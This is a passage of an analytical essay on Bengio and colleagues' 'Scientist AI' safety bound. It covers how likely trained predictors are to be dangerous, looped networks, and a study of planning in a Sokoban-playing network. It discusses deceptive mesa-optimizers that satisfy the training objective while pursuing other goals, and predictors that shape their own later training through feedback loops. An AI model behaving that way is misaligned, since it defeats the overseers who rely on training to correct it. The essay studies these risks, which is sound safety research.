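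They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence. C_bad should be small because no training signal favors dangerous Predictors. Training could favor them only if they happened to share a feature that affects optimization, such as the size of their gradients.

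The argument does not rule out an optimizer hidden in the weights, but Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or require the same coordinated errors. The bound counts dangerous Predictors whether the harm comes from a search, a reflex or an ordinary approximation error, so it avoids the dispute over definitions.

The bound also does not establish whether the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that separately, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk.

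### Whether iteration weakens the bound

Pressure toward iteration could raise C_bad. Suppose one in a million networks in some band contains a general search routine, training raises this share to nearly one, and only networks with such a routine can be dangerous. Training would then raise the dangerous fraction about a millionfold. But if only 10⁻²⁰ of the networks with a search routine are dangerous, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is still only about 10⁻²⁰.

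Some of the pressure toward iteration may not appear in C_bad. If networks without a loop cannot reach a certain loss band, almost every network in that band already has a loop, and training only moves the Predictor into the band. In both cases, the important quantity is how many networks with a general search routine are dangerous.

The chatbot calculation is a poor guide to the fraction of networks that are dangerous, because a shared routine makes errors correlated. Suppose a network uses one procedure to weigh explanations of a conversation, and the procedure gives too little weight to gradual manipulation. The network could then misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one network in 1,000 had this fault, the dangerous fraction would be about 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

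The more detailed version of the bound has the same weakness. In its simplest case, the dangerous fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of independent directions in which Predictors in a band can differ from the posterior. Suppose 1 percent of the directions are relevant to the harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if at least 10 percent of its squared deviation lies in them. With a million directions, the dangerous fraction is at most exp(−72,000). With 100 directions, it is at most exp(−7.2), or about 0.0007.

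Bengio and colleagues take the number of directions to be roughly the astronomical number of possible queries. But a network has at most one direction per weight, and far fewer may matter if it answers most queries through a single routine. Seven million weights, as in some of the looped Sudoku solvers, would still be plenty if they varied independently. The estimate fails if the differences relevant to safety depend on only a few settings of the shared routine.

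Training can also correct faults more easily in a shared routine. If the routine weighs explanations badly, it will usually give bad answers to ordinary queries too, which raises the loss. The faults that survive affect only rare queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their sparsity estimate can collapse if harmful deviations lie along directions that barely change the loss. They therefore require safety-relevant queries to make up a minimum share of training. At a share of 1 percent, an error of 1 nat on these queries would add 0.01 to the average loss. The minimum share would also strengthen the pressure to iterate on safety queries that take long calculations.

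My reading of these effects would be easy to overstate without experiments, and Bengio and colleagues do suggest some.

 

Bengio and colleagues propose sampling networks within a narrow loss band and having red teams look for dangerous ones. This test could refute a claim that R_shell is small if the red teams found many, but it could not confirm the claim. Randomly initialized networks almost never reach the loss of a trained one, so the sampling would need special methods, such as the noisy gradient descent and statistical physics techniques they mention. Using the test to compare looped and plain networks at equal loss would address iteration directly.

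### Critics of the proposal

Online critics of the 2025 version of Scientist AI objected that selection for accuracy could itself produce a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a mesa-optimizer with some other goal could model the training objective and satisfy it as a means to that goal. Training loss might then not distinguish it from an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that such networks are rare within each band, so the dispute is about the size of R_shell.

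Critics also worried that a predictor could influence its own later training by affecting events that enter its training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run trains on a fixed dataset, so it does not reward attempts to shape future data. But they allow the dataset for a later run to include observed consequences of deployment. Consequence-invariance therefore holds within each run, but a feedback loop remains across runs. Developers could unintentionally strengthen this loop, for example by keeping the designs that customers like best.

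Early critics argued that a predictor that ignores the effects of its own answers would be wrong about a world in which people act on them. The 2026 version addresses this by having the Predictor model each release as an intervention.

The bound does not address other objections. An honest predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an agent, and someone could use a safe Predictor as a component of an unsafe system. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees do not cover human misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor.

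A more general criticism is that the debate focuses too much on explicit search. A controller that steers without searching, such as the token-steering Predictor, uses little computation, so limits on internal iteration would not remove it.

### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

Networks trained by reward provide a contrast. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a recurrent network trained on the game represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. This representation helps produce the actions. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

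The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra rounds of computation before it commits to a push. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues showed that training rewards this pacing. Here, the choice to compute longer is an action in the environment. A looped Sudoku solver can also gain accuracy from more rounds, but those rounds change nothing outside the network.

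*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network builds its plans. Certain channels of its internal state hold a map of the level. High activity at a square means that a box there will be pushed in the channel's assigned direction. Learned filters extend the planned paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, and obstacles produce negative values that block them. The filters encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game.

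The network learned this procedure through model-free training, with no simulator to plan with and no example plans. This is good evidence that reward training can produce internal planning in a network with a loop. It is less clear that the network is a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because growing paths from both ends does not require comparing scores for complete plans.

The Sokoban network and the Sudoku solver HRM both refine a draft over repeated steps, but the Sokoban draft determines the network's next actions, and training selected for the results of those actions. The comparison supports the view that the training signal matters more for agency than the presence of a loop. It does not show that a predictor would never plan, since a predictor trained on records of skilled Sokoban games would also have to work out where the boxes go next. Researchers could train one and check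 whether it develops the same path channels, and whether anything in it favors solved levels when the recorded players do not.
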